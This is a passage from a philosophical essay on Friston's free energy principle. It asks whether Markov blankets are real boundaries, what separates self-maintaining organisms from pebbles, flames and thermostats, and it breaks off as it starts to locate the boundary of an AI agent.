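At a distance of 0.5 the rate is about +0.065, so the cell moves away. At 1 it is about −0.049, so the cell moves closer. It comes to rest at a distance of about 0.69. A physicist could write the same equation as a force that repels at short range and attracts at long range, without mentioning beliefs. We would learn nothing from a control that used this exact force, because it would give the same result as the original.

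More informative controls would change what the cells expect or how the force arises. One would keep every equation and change only the pattern of "yes" and "no" in the table. If sensing is mutual and every cell senses its own type, there are only four patterns, not counting those that differ only in the types' names: all three pairs of types communicate, two do (the blanket pattern), one does, or none do. If the layered disc appears only with the blanket pattern, the beliefs about a blanket produce it, whereas if it also appears with the others, the rest of the coupling is enough.

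Another control would remove the beliefs and give the cells a simple attraction and repulsion of the same range, with no types to infer. If the cells formed a single compact cluster, that would show how much of the result comes from crowding. Palacios and colleagues report neither run, and a limited search found neither elsewhere. A related test, which they left to later work, would block the larger blankets and compare free energy with and without them.

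Later simulations have partly relaxed the assumptions. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, review work in which particles move together as a group just by preferring a certain distance from their neighbours. These particles have no beliefs about a larger structure, but their preferred distance is equivalent to the force in the example above. Waade and colleagues, who include Friston, also note that some earlier simulations lack easily distinguished internal and blanket states. In their own simulation, a group of agents repeatedly chooses among three options with uncertain rewards, and the programmers fix the group's blanket in advance. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) likewise makes a collective blanket depend on a condition that the group must already meet.

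### Chemical spots that form, divide and die

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) is the strongest recent test found of a boundary that the simulation's rules do not specify. It simulates two diffusing chemicals. The model supplies the first, a substrate, everywhere. The second consumes the substrate to make more of itself, and steadily decays. From a suitable starting patch, the second chemical forms round spots that grow, split in two, compete for substrate and die. Small random noise does not start the pattern, so new spots come from existing ones.

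The two equations contain no beliefs or variational free energy, yet they produce bounded things that persist and reproduce, which is more than Friston's soup did. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) describes similar findings in Lenia, a grid-based artificial world where local rules produce self-maintaining "creatures", some of which move or copy themselves. A system can therefore form a boundary without representing it or following an explicit free-energy rule.

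Defenders would say that the principle covers these systems too. Palacios and colleagues name reaction–diffusion patterns among its realisations, but add that the pattern must have a Markov blanket. Pearson tested whether the spots have one. In about 96,000 observations, he compared the concentration of the self-copying chemical in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside. He used the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the proposed blanket. If it were one, the two concentrations would be independent once the flow was known. In a linear analysis, accounting for the flow removed only about 38 per cent of the variance they shared.

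A measure that also detects nonlinear dependence gave a worse result. The dependence between inside and outside rose from 0.075 nats when the flow was unknown to 0.130 nats when it was known. Pearson attributes the rise to the flow responding to both sides, so that knowing it creates a dependence between them. Using the concentrations at the edge itself instead reduced the dependence only to 0.061 nats.

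Pearson then tried a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as a spot's radius. The dependence between the spot and the region beyond the band was at most 0.005 nats, compared with 0.173 when he used only the flow. For disks of the same size placed in the gaps between spots, a band two-thirds as wide was enough to screen them. Having such a blanket therefore does not distinguish the spots from the gaps, just as it does not distinguish a fish from the seawater beside it.

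Pearson also fitted a variational free energy to the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and then fell. A simple measure of how far a spot's profile departed from the average gave nearly the same curve (correlation 0.93). A free energy that follows the life cycle in this way is therefore weak evidence of inference, since one can be calculated for a system governed entirely by two chemical equations.

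His study is a preprint, covers one setting of one model, and uses equations without random noise. It also tests for a blanket only at a single moment, so the spots might still have one over their whole histories. The result still counts against the idea that anything that forms and keeps a visible edge has a blanket at that edge.

The simulations give good evidence that local interactions can form and maintain boundaries, but they do not show that the free energy principle explains why. In the soup and the chemical spots, forces or reactions produce the boundaries without any free-energy rule. In the simulation by Palacios and colleagues, free-energy minimisation moves the cells, but towards a separation that the programmers had already encoded in them.

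### Joining together and splitting apart

In the simulation by Palacios and colleagues, separate cells gather into groups and the groups into a larger whole, whereas the division claim is about a whole that splits into compartments. Friston's soup also starts with separate particles. Neither simulation gives the system a limited supply of thermodynamic free energy to share among its measurements, so neither tests the premise on which Fields's argument depends.

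Pearson's spots divide into two separate spots rather than forming compartments inside one. Those that divided took a median of 1,265 time units, about twice the roughly 660 he reported in 1993 for an isolated spot. He attributes the delay to competition for substrate. A shortage that slows reproduction could still favour internal compartments in a more complex system.

Experiments with frog eggs bear more directly on the division claim. When biologists crush the eggs and mix their contents, the cytoplasm can sort itself into cell-sized compartments within about an hour. This sorting needs ATP and microtubules, protein filaments that help to organise a cell's interior. So an undivided mixture can divide without anyone specifying where the boundaries should go. But the need for ATP shows only that the process uses energy, not that a shortage of energy causes it. To test Fields's argument,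 an experimenter could lower the ATP supply in steps while keeping the other ingredients the same. If scarcity drives division, less ATP should produce more compartments over some range, until there is too little for any to form.

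## Whether a statistical boundary is a real one

A statistical boundary and a physical edge can exist without each other. The visible edges of Pearson's chemical spots are not Markov blankets, and there are blankets in the gaps between the spots, where no edge exists. This leaves open whether a blanket is ever part of an organism, as a membrane is, or only part of a scientist's description. The boundary, formation and division claims mean different things depending on the answer.

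### Two uses of one idea

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. One is part of a model and is used to save work. They call it a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist who coined the original term. One of their examples is a model with 18 unknown quantities. To estimate the tenth, a statistician would normally have to average over the other 17. Six of these form its blanket, so the statistician can ignore the remaining 11. People who use a blanket this way don't take the six quantities to be a physical boundary around the tenth.

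A "Friston blanket", as Bruineberg and colleagues call it, is supposed to be part of the world. It is the edge that separates an organism from its environment, and the organism dies if it breaks down. Bruineberg and colleagues show writers slipping from using "Markov blanket" for a statistical description to using it for this real edge. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston write that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket". A page later, they write that a system exists only while it conserves "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". The first claim could be true of any convenient description, but the second is about what keeps an organism in existence.

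The mathematics of conditional independence does not by itself show that a division in a model is also a division in the organism. That conclusion requires the further premise that the model's variables and links match real parts and influences closely enough for one division to imply the other. Bruineberg and colleagues say that this premise needs its own argument, that nobody has offered one, and that all the interesting conclusions may end up depending on it. They don't claim to have refuted the premise.

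They have no objection to much of the brain research that uses the principle. A neuroscientist may build a statistical model to find out which model of the world an animal's brain uses, and test it against brain recordings and eye movements. Blankets may appear in the neuroscientist's model or in the animal's, but they are not the edge of the animal in either case.

### A hammer in the blanket

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a command from the brain to the same neurons, and a bystander could move the leg by kicking it. As a network of causes, this is:

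doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons
patient's intention → brain's command → spinal neurons
spinal neurons → leg movement ← bystander's kick

In a network like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket is the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer.

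Suppose that the command and the hammer blow each occur on one occasion in ten, independently, and that either is enough to make the neurons fire. When the neurons fire, the probability that the brain sent a command is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 per cent. If we then learn that the hammer struck, the probability falls back to 10 per cent. The hammer carries information about the command that the firing alone does not, so the statistical boundary has to include it, even though nobody would call a doctor's hammer part of a patient's boundary.

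Choosing the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't help. Their Markov blanket consists of the hammer, the brain's command, the leg movement and the bystander's kick. The patient's own intention is then an external state, like the doctor's. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether this means the spinal neurons are inferring the doctor's intentions.

A defender could answer that a patient is more than one variable. If we count the patient's intention, the command, the neurons and the leg movement as internal, the blanket consists of the hammer and the kick. Both strike the body, but the blanket includes no part of the body's surface because the network has no variable for skin.

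The blanket also changes when a modeller adds or removes variables, even though the patient stays the same. Strictly, the hammer stretches a tendon, and the stretch activates the spinal neurons. If the network includes the stretch, the blanket of the brain's command contains the stretch and the hammer becomes external. If the original network instead leaves out the spinal neurons, so that the hammer and the command act directly on the leg, the blanket includes both the hammer and the bystander's kick.

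Adding detail does not settle where the boundary lies, because one can usually find a closer cause. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who follows the chain of causes inwards until only the chemicals at the nearest synapse are left. The available data also limit the choice of variables. For example, a brain scan that averages over many thousands of neurons cannot reveal a Markov blanket around one of them.

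These examples show that a blanket depends on the model, but they don't show that no blanket is real. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, yet surveyors with different rulers still agree on where the land ends. A realist could look for blankets that stay in the same place under many sensible choices of variables, and take that stability as evidence that the boundary is real. The blankets in the knee-jerk networks are not stable in this way, though a cell's might be.

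### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) deny that the free energy principle is as general as its defenders claim. The trick is to use Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every kind of system. A theorist first decides that a brain or a cell is the system of interest, then sorts the variables so that it has a blanket, and concludes that it performs inference. The blanket cannot explain why the brain or the cell counts as a system, because the theorist chose the system before identifying the blanket.

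The 18-variable network has the same problem. Nothing in it is inside or outside until someone labels a variable as internal, and a different label gives a different blanket. In his primordial soup, Friston chose in advance to have eight internal particles. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he also did not justify counting only the particles' electrochemical effects on one another, and ignoring the forces that pushed and pulled them, when he looked for the blanket.

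*One person's modus ponens* replies that the argument by Raja and colleagues is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work on the principle answers the issues they raise. Accepting approximate blankets would let the principle cover more systems. But it would also strengthen the complaint about fitting, because the easier it is to fit a blanket to any chosen system, the less we learn from finding one.

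Choosing the system first is harmless if the proposed blanket can then fail a test. *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism* describes a suitable procedure, in which researchers take a system's membrane, capsule or skin, where it has one, as the blanket and check whether the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket's states, to within measurement error. Pearson applied a similar test to the edges of his spots, and they failed. He notes that his spots trivially have a "Markov blanket" if the term just means the boundary of any persisting structure that exchanges material with its surroundings. Used that loosely, the term adds no information beyond what a microscope shows.

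### The symmetry objection

Even a real and stable blanket would leave a problem for the claim that the inside models the outside, because the relation is symmetric. If the inside is independent of the outside given the blanket, the outside is also independent of the inside. In the earlier three-variable example, the internal and external averages were both *b*/2, so an observer could treat the external state as encoding a belief about the internal one, and the free energy would be the same.

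The labels "sensory" and "active" do not give the relation a direction either. If we swap "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active", the rule about which direct influences are missing stays the same. Bruineberg and colleagues say that these missing links create an "interactional asymmetry" between agent and environment, but the pattern is the same from both sides, since the organism's actions count as sensations for the environment.

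Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Markov blankets of life* that one can regard a fish's body as a model of how water flows around it. By the same reasoning, the water is a model of the fish, since its swirls reflect how the fish moves.

In some systems, only the environment does any modelling. Suppose there are two blanket variables, and the average internal state depends only on their sum. The environment also has two variables, whose averages each follow a different blanket variable. Anyone who knows the environment's average state can work out the internal average, so by this standard the environment models the organism. The organism does not model the environment, because many different external averages are compatible with the same internal one. This case may well be common, since environments usually have far more variables than the organisms in them.

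Ramstead and colleagues accept the symmetry. They write that subsystems separated by a blanket track each other's statistical properties, and that an object reflects its environment "and vice versa". Their position is consistent as long as "modelling" means only statistical tracking. But the blanket then can't distinguish an agent from its surroundings, because the surroundings would qualify too.

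Breaking the symmetry requires a difference between the two sides that is not part of the blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that their account of inference covers coupled pendulums, which nobody would call autonomous, but they call this "mere" active inference. The difference they propose is that organisms engage in "adaptive" active inference, meaning they can also change how they are coupled to their environment, as a fish does when it turns towards food. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what fish can do and not on their having blankets. It therefore supports the view that the interesting conclusions depend on additional premises.

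### Real blankets that need not be skins

Kirchhoff and colleagues also defend the realist reading. They argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, that a cell ceases to exist if its blanket deteriorates, and that the blanket need not coincide with the organism's physical boundary. On their account, blankets are nested and extend beyond the organism into its local environment. The boundary of a spider that senses prey through its web might then include the web.

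If a Markov blanket need not coincide with the skin, realists can accept results like Pearson's, but they lose the easiest way to check their claim. When the visible edge fails to screen the inside from the outside, they can look for a blanket further in or further out. The thick bands around Pearson's spots suggest that this search will often succeed, even where there is no organism.

Bruineberg and colleagues find a tension in a 2019 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and others, which describes letting biological systems "carve out their own boundaries" but also refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". A theorist who can place blankets around a cell, half a cell or a species is deciding where the boundaries go.

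A blanket that coincides with a physical surface can also mislead. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) identifies the blanket of a cup with its wall, rim and handle, while distinguishing the mathematical definition of a blanket from its interpretation as a physical surface. The variables in this model are places, so an imaginary layer in the middle of the tea would also count as a blanket, like the layer around a cubic metre of seawater. The model yields a surface because of how the modeller chose the variables, and the cup is special for reasons other than having a blanket, such as being solid.

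A realist could give up the idea that boundaries are sharp. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the sharp boundary with a continuously varying quantity that measures how strongly internal states are screened off from external ones at each place. Such a quantity could be as real as temperature, and an organism's edge might be where it changes steeply. Researchers would still have to show that it changes more steeply at the edges of organisms than elsewhere.

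### Inference as a useful fiction

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bruineberg and colleagues with 35 commentaries. Some commentators agreed that blankets do not settle what exists and saw no harm in that. Others wanted less metaphysics and better methods for finding blankets in data. Some distinguished blankets at a single moment from blankets unrolled over time. Others complained that theorists who freely relabel states as internal or external can use causal language without accepting its commitments. In their reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and Dewhurst (2022) stood by their criticism and asked whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what they commit their users to, and what they can explain.

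The fullest defence comes from Ramstead and colleagues, who deny that they confuse a scientist's map with the territory it describes. They distinguish the generative model, which belongs to the scientist, from the guess about external states that the internal states appear to encode. On this account, the brain does not contain the generative model, and saying that it does would confuse the map with the territory. They see the principle as a way for scientists to model things that seem, from outside, to be modelling their surroundings.

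Inference is then an explanatory fiction that the object itself "may or may not" entertain. Ramstead and colleagues find this fiction useful because following the slope of free energy can be easier than solving the equations for how two systems affect each other. They add that internal states are unobservable by construction, so a modeller may describe them in any way that the observable evidence supports.

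Neuroscientists do, however, observe internal states by putting electrodes into brains. An electrode links inside and outside without going through the senses or the muscles, so either the original blanket no longer holds or the electrode has become part of it. Internal states are therefore unobservable only under the original partition, which the experiment has changed.

A bigger difficulty is that Ramstead and colleagues treat inference as a fiction but not the blanket. They apply the principle where a blanket exists, and they count the blanket as part of the real system's causal structure. Bruineberg and colleagues said that this premise needed an argument, and the defence doesn't provide one. A consistent fictionalist could treat the blanket as a fiction too, but would then have no grounds for saying where an organism really ends.

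A fiction also has to be useful to be justified. Bruineberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg described a steam engine and its mechanical speed governor as performing active inference. Engineers can already predict the engine's speed from its mechanics, and the three researchers asked what anyone could gain by adding inference.

### A relation between variables and a wall of lipids

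A Markov blanket is a relation between variables that indicates that two things are separate but not what keeps them apart. This is the main objection Firaux, Greenstein and colleagues (2026) raise in *Beyond representations*. They accept the mathematics but argue that a theory of living things also needs a physical structure that does the separating. For cells, they propose the lipid membrane.

This seems right, and it does not depend on Firaux and colleagues' speculative theory that waves in membranes and the adjacent water store information as interference patterns. In their simulation, a program recalled stored patterns from noisy cues. With 32 patterns in one shared medium, the interference method scored 0.97 and a method based on active inference scored 0.47. As they acknowledge, the simulation contains no membrane, so it does not show that real membranes store information this way.

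They also say the cell membrane is the boundary that active inference formalises as the Markov blanket, although they objected earlier that any system admits infinitely many blankets. Biologists would have to measure whether a membrane's states screen a cell's interior from its surroundings.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) reaches a similar position from a theory of agency. It treats blankets as redescriptions of how events in a system depend on one another over time. These dependencies come from the system's organisation, so the blanket cannot make the system an agent, and having one does not make anything alive.

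### What each reading does to the three claims

If blankets are only tools, the boundary claim means that scientists can usefully define a blanket in a model of almost any distinct thing. This is probably true, but we learn little about cells from it. The formation claim no longer makes sense as stated, because an organism cannot repair a boundary that exists only in a scientist's model. Biologists can still ask whether a cell repairs its membrane, but they don't need blankets to do so. The division claim becomes a claim about which models are convenient. This fits what Fields and his co-authors admit, that representing a system as one component or several is a theoretical choice.

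On the realist reading, all three claims are about organisms and could be false. The boundary claim requires a blanket that still exists after reasonable changes of variables. A biologist could test the formation claim by damaging a cell and measuring whether the independence of inside and outside disappears and then returns. The division claim requires new blankets to appear inside a system while the list of variables stays the same. Otherwise, a more detailed model could produce them without any change in the system.

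The fiction view leaves the boundary claim as an assumption and reduces the formation claim to the statement that a system looks as if it were maintaining itself. A fictional inference cannot repair a membrane or make a system divide in order to predict better, so the cause of any repair must lie in the chemistry. A shortage of thermodynamic free energy is real, however, so the part of Fields's argument that rests on the energy budget is unaffected.

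If the blanket is a relation that a membrane maintains, supporters of the boundary claim must show in each case which physical structure screens off the inside from the outside. The formation and division claims then become questions about materials, such as how lipids close into a membrane and how organelles acquire membranes. A shortage of energy could explain compartments only if it changed how those materials behave.

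## What separates self-maintenance from mere persistence

A cell's membrane lasts only while the cell keeps supplying it with lipids and proteins, whereas a pebble's surface needs no such work and may outlast thousands of generations of cells. Yet the free energy principle describes both in the same way. Anyone who holds the formation claim, that systems obeying the principle build and repair their boundaries, has to explain what the cell does that the pebble doesn't.

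### The pebble problem

To show how easily the principle applies to a pebble, van Es and Kirchhoff treat its minerals as the internal states and the surrounding river as the external ones. The sensory states are the pressure and heat acting on the surface, and the active states are the heat the pebble gives off. If this arrangement is a Markov blanket, one can describe the pebble's inside as minimising free energy, just as one can an organism's.

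In 2007, Friston and Klaas Stephan asked how a plant differs from a stone. They answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and stays far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. But this doesn't distinguish plants from candle flames, which are also far from equilibrium.

In 2013 Friston suggested that circulating flow might distinguish self-maintenance from mere persistence, because an organism keeps moving through a limited range of states while a stone hardly moves. Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, her doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, replies that planetary orbits and the Earth's water cycle circulate too. She adds that a system can minimise free energy with or without circulating flow, so the principle gives no reason to connect that flow with life.

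Friston's 2019 monograph separates "active" from "inert" particles by their information length, which is roughly a measure of how varied a thing's states are. A pebble scores low, but van Es and Kirchhoff point out that a shingle beach would score much higher. If each pebble could lie in only two positions, 10 pebbles would have 1,024 possible arrangements and 100 would have about 10³⁰. A large enough beach might therefore score as high as a bacterium.

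The main problem with using information length to identify self-maintenance is that a beach scores higher just by having more pebbles, which does nothing to keep the beach in existence. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that information length gives a difference of degree where they want a difference in kind, but that is not a serious fault, since life presumably arose by degrees.

### Processes that keep one another going

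The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind to an organism's activity in staying alive, offers a more promising distinction. It starts from the claim that homeostasis, which means keeping some quantity within limits despite disturbances, is not enough for self-maintenance. A human body does this when it keeps its temperature near 37 degrees, but simple machines can do it too.

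A network of processes is operationally closed if each process helps to keep at least one other in the network going, and at least one other helps to keep it going. The network is also precarious if each process would stop without the support of the others. In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer call systems that meet both conditions "autonomous".

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced a stricter requirement, autopoiesis, in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network running and mark it off in space as a distinct thing.

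Van Es and Kirchhoff illustrate closure with a simplified cell. Metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange supplies both metabolism and the membrane. The surroundings provide food, but the cell in this example does nothing to maintain that supply, so the supply is not part of the loop.

Closure requires the parts of a system to depend on each other for their existence, not just to influence each other. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, as Nave notes, but the barometer still exists when the pressure falls. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam influence each other until they swing in step. One can label their parts external, sensory, internal and active, so they form the loop that Friston's theory requires, but either clock would keep running if someone took the other away.

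Applying these definitions to five systems gives the following results:

| System | Homeostasis | Operational closure | Precariousness | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | no | no | no | no |
| Pendulum | yes, in a broad sense | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes, for the room | no | no | no |
| Candle flame | yes, within limits | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | yes |

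Van Es and Kirchhoff looked for a loop among the processes that shape a pebble in a river. Flowing water carries the pebble along and knocks it against harder objects that wear it down. The wear does not keep the water flowing or the pebble moving, so there is no loop. These processes also eventually destroy the pebble. The chemical bonds that hold it together last without any continuing process to support them.

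A disturbed pendulum returns to its resting position, which is homeostasis only in a very broad sense. A thermostat holds a room's temperature steady but does nothing to maintain its own parts. If the electricity fails, the thermostat stays intact and works again when the power returns.

A candle flame is autonomous by the definition above, though few people would accept that. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the wax evaporates, and the burning vapour produces more heat. If any step stops, the others soon stop too. The criterion of autopoiesis excludes the flame because it makes neither its wax nor its wick.

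A flame also does nothing to find more wax when the candle burns low, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when sugar becomes scarce. Di Paolo and colleagues call this capacity adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings to avoid conditions that would destroy it.

### What stays the same in a living thing

Di Paolo and colleagues argue that Friston confused a system's structure with its organisation when he attributed autopoiesis to anything with a steady state and a Markov blanket. Structure is the actual components and the relations between them, while organisation is the more abstract pattern of relations that makes the system one of a certain kind.

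A caterpillar remains a self-producing system as it becomes a butterfly, even though its structure changes drastically. A pebble keeps much the same structure for centuries but is never organised to produce itself. A steady state specifies how often a system occupies each of its states. This is a fact about the system's structure, so it cannot show that the system produces itself.

Di Paolo and colleagues give the counterexample of a crystal that forms in a supersaturated solution, one that holds more dissolved material than is stable. The crystal organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it does not keep regenerating the processes that produced it.

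They also reject the claim, made by Ramstead and others, that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of operational closure. The closed network produces the cell's membrane, so the membrane is part of the network rather than a wrapper around it. Some of the processes that keep a cell distinct happen well inside it. For example, many bacteria use a defence called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses.

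Outside influences can also bypass the membrane. Ionising radiation may damage a cell's DNA without first changing the membrane's state, and the cell can remain operationally closed if it repairs the damage. A defender of the principle could count the damaged DNA as a sensory state, but then the blanket would run through the middle of the cell. Di Paolo and colleagues think further work might meet this challenge.

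Di Paolo and colleagues think the conflict over history is more fundamental. The classical version of the principle assumes a steady state, but an organism's past changes what it can do and what it needs. Leaves feed a caterpillar but are no use to the nectar-drinking butterfly it becomes. A potter learns to feel whether clay is ready to shape, a difference that meant nothing to them before training. They describe such events as changes in the variables and laws that govern the organism, not only in the variables' values.

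Di Paolo and colleagues consider two replies. A defender could assign one steady state to a whole lifetime, within which the organism moves between temporary patterns of behaviour. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested something similar about insects that undergo metamorphosis. But a steady state fixes the long-run share of time spent on each activity, which leaves no room for learning to drive or giving up a hobby for good. Alternatively, a defender could assume a steady state only within each temporary pattern. The principle would then not cover the transitions between patterns, which Di Paolo and colleagues expect to be frequent.

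This objection is weaker against newer versions of the principle, which define Markov blankets over whole histories, a definition that does not require a steady state. Some apparent changes of law also disappear when a modeller adds variables. When *E. coli* begins to make enzymes for digesting lactose, a modeller can describe this as a change in the laws of its metabolism, or can keep the laws fixed by adding the activity of the lactose genes to the model.

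One of Di Paolo and colleagues' main arguments is that an adaptive system has to change its own laws, because under fixed laws a system heading for destruction would stay on course. That follows only if the model leaves out whatever the organism adjusts. If the model includes a starving bacterium's genes, for example, the bacterium's switch to lactose is part of its course under fixed laws.

The objection still holds if organisms acquire variables that nobody could have listed beforehand. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue that they do. They propose that a living system's disorganisation makes possible an "unprestatable" reorganisation, one that nobody could specify in advance, and that this keeps the system's evolution open-ended. If they are right, even a very long list of variables will eventually fail to describe an organism or its descendants.

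It is hard to show that nobody could have foreseen a change, because the people who missed it may just have known too little. It is easier to test whether a particular model predicts the change. Biologists could fit a model to an animal before metamorphosis and check how well it predicts the animal's behaviour afterwards. If it failed, they would learn where that model stops working, though a better one might still succeed.

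### A power grid and a bacterium

Nave's main objection is that stability under disturbance does not distinguish a mechanism from an agent that produces itself. She traces the principle's account of survival to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control systems. Ashby defined survival as keeping certain essential variables within limits. In his view, an organism and a pendulum both return to stability and differ only in the complexity of their means.

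In the 1940s Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to illustrate how adaptive behaviour could be explained without mentioning purposes. When a disturbance pushed its variables out of bounds, the machine changed its own settings at random until it became stable again. According to Nave, Friston restated Ashby's idea in terms of surprisal but described the systems as actively maintaining themselves. She argues that defenders of the free energy principle must either treat this talk of agency as a convenient way of speaking or apply it to pendulums too.

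Her test case is the control centre near Reading that balances Britain's electricity supply with demand. The centre forecasts demand and the weather's effects, and can call on a hydroelectric station in Wales when people need more power. It even depends on its own success, because its backup generators would eventually run out in a long blackout.

If the centre did lose power, its transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it could start again once the supply returned. One activity in the control centre depends on another, but the parts do not depend on the activity to exist. A bacterium's parts do, because its enzymes and membrane break down unless metabolism replaces them, and metabolism cannot run without them.

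Nave draws this contrast too sharply. Copper corrodes and transistors fail, though usually over years. Some bacteria form spores that survive for decades with almost no metabolism, and laboratories freeze ordinary bacteria and revive them years later. How quickly parts decay without activity therefore depends on conditions as well as the kind of system. A better distinction is that the bacterium makes its own replacement parts, whereas engineers make and fit the control centre's.

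Nave also finds the usual enactive definition of autonomy too weak, because closure among processes doesn't capture how an organism's structure and activity depend on each other. In the water cycle, for example, evaporation supplies rain and rain supplies water for further evaporation, but hardly anyone now regards the weather as an agent.

She prefers closure of constraints, an account developed by Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint is a structure that directs a process without being used up during it. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, and a wick constrains the flow of wax. A system has closure of constraints when the processes its constraints direct also rebuild those constraints. A bacterium, for example, uses enzymes to make more enzymes. A flame slowly burns its wick away and cannot make another, so this account excludes the flame without requiring a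 membrane.

Nave extends the criticism in her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). On her reading, the principle centrally requires a living system to keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. But a living system may have to abandon its usual pattern to survive, as a bacterium does when it stops growing and forms a spore.

### Whether the replies draw on the principle

Defenders of the free energy principle can answer the pebble problem by adding a condition that pebbles fail. The principle then works as a theory of self-maintenance only if the condition comes from the principle itself and picks out the right systems.

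Van Es and Kirchhoff try to express precarious closure in terms of the free energy principle. They give each process in the loop a Markov blanket and put a larger blanket around the whole loop. If one process enables another, the active states of the first largely determine the sensory states of the second. The second process then has low surprisal, given what the first is doing.

They concede that the translation is incomplete. A shingle beach also consists of things with Markov blankets inside a larger blanket, so this nesting is not enough for self-maintenance. Strong influence also doesn't show that one process enables another, since the influence may be harmful. Their version also implies that if one process stopped, the surprisal of the processes it supports would rise sharply and the whole network would collapse, one process after another. But organisms often have backups, which is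 why a person can live with one kidney.

The free energy principle supplies part of what van Es and Kirchhoff need to distinguish self-maintenance from mere persistence. A system in a steady state far from equilibrium depends on continual exchange with its surroundings, so the system as a whole is precarious. But this is equally true of a flame. A cell differs from a pebble because its processes enable one another in a loop, an idea van Es and Kirchhoff take from enactive theory.

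*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston and colleagues, 2023) draws a distinction using the principle's own four kinds of state. It sorts particles, its general word for things with blankets, by whether active states influence internal states directly. In what it calls strange particles, active states influence internal states only through their effects on sensory states, so an observer can describe such a particle as inferring what it is doing. The paper proposes this as a way to describe agency.

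Classifying systems by whether they have to infer their own actions does not identify the ones whose actions keep them in existence. An electronic thermostat seems to have the structure of a strange particle, which has to infer its own actions. Its switch turns on the heating without acting on the control chip, which registers the result only when the sensor warms up. An animal cell may lack that structure, because the actin filaments that Friston counts as active states also push directly on the cell's interior.

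Another reply, which Nave attributes to Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson, ranks systems by how complex their models are and how far ahead those models predict. A system that can compare several possible futures ranks above one that only corrects present errors. This captures a real difference between planning and reacting, but it would put the grid's control centre, which forecasts demand, above *E. coli*, which steers by comparing its surroundings now with those of a few seconds ago. The principle's "if … then" statement doesn't determine how far ahead a model predicts either, so researchers have to find that out for each system.

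A defender could say that the principle is useful because it gives researchers one language for describing many kinds of system, and that it was never a definition of life. Nave mentions a modest version of this view, in which the principle is a set of tools for finding what distinguishes cognitive systems from others. The view is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it has to give up the general form of the formation claim. If a pebble obeys the principle but neither builds nor repairs its boundary, then obeying the principle is not enough to make a system build or repair one.

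### Tests for a self-maintaining agent

A self-maintaining agent is a system whose own activity maintains the conditions that activity depends on. *Biological Organization*, an introduction to this approach in the philosophy of biology, describes living systems as using energy and materials to build and repair their parts, and as regulating their activities according to internal and external conditions. Together with the cases above, this suggests five tests, none of which requires calculating a variational free energy.

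1. Do the system's parts decay sooner when its activity stops? The experimenter has to specify the temperature and the waiting time, because a frozen bacterium can look as inert as a pebble.
2. If something damages a part, does the system rebuild it? A flame recovers its shape after a draught, but it cannot replace a broken wick.
3. Do the system's parts and processes sustain one another? Stopping them one at a time would help to show this, although a backup may hide the loss of any single one.
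4. If its present behaviour would destroy it, does the system change that behaviour in time? A bacterium can swim towards food, while a thermostat does nothing about a failing battery beyond perhaps showing a warning light.
5. Does the system do the work of maintenance itself? Every organism takes in materials, and many depend on other organisms, so outside supplies do not count against it. A system fails if someone else has to make its replacement parts and fit them.

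## Where the boundary of an AI system lies

The free energy principle applies only to a system with a boundary, so anyone who applies these tests to an AI system must first say which system they mean. A biologist who asks whether a bacterium repairs itself can point to the bacterium, but an AI agent may run on many computers at once from one set of model weights, keep its notes in a database, and depend on staff who maintain the machines. Any of these could count as "the system".

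One example of an AI system is an agent that fixes faults in companies' software. Its core is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A surrounding program passes requests to the model, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results.

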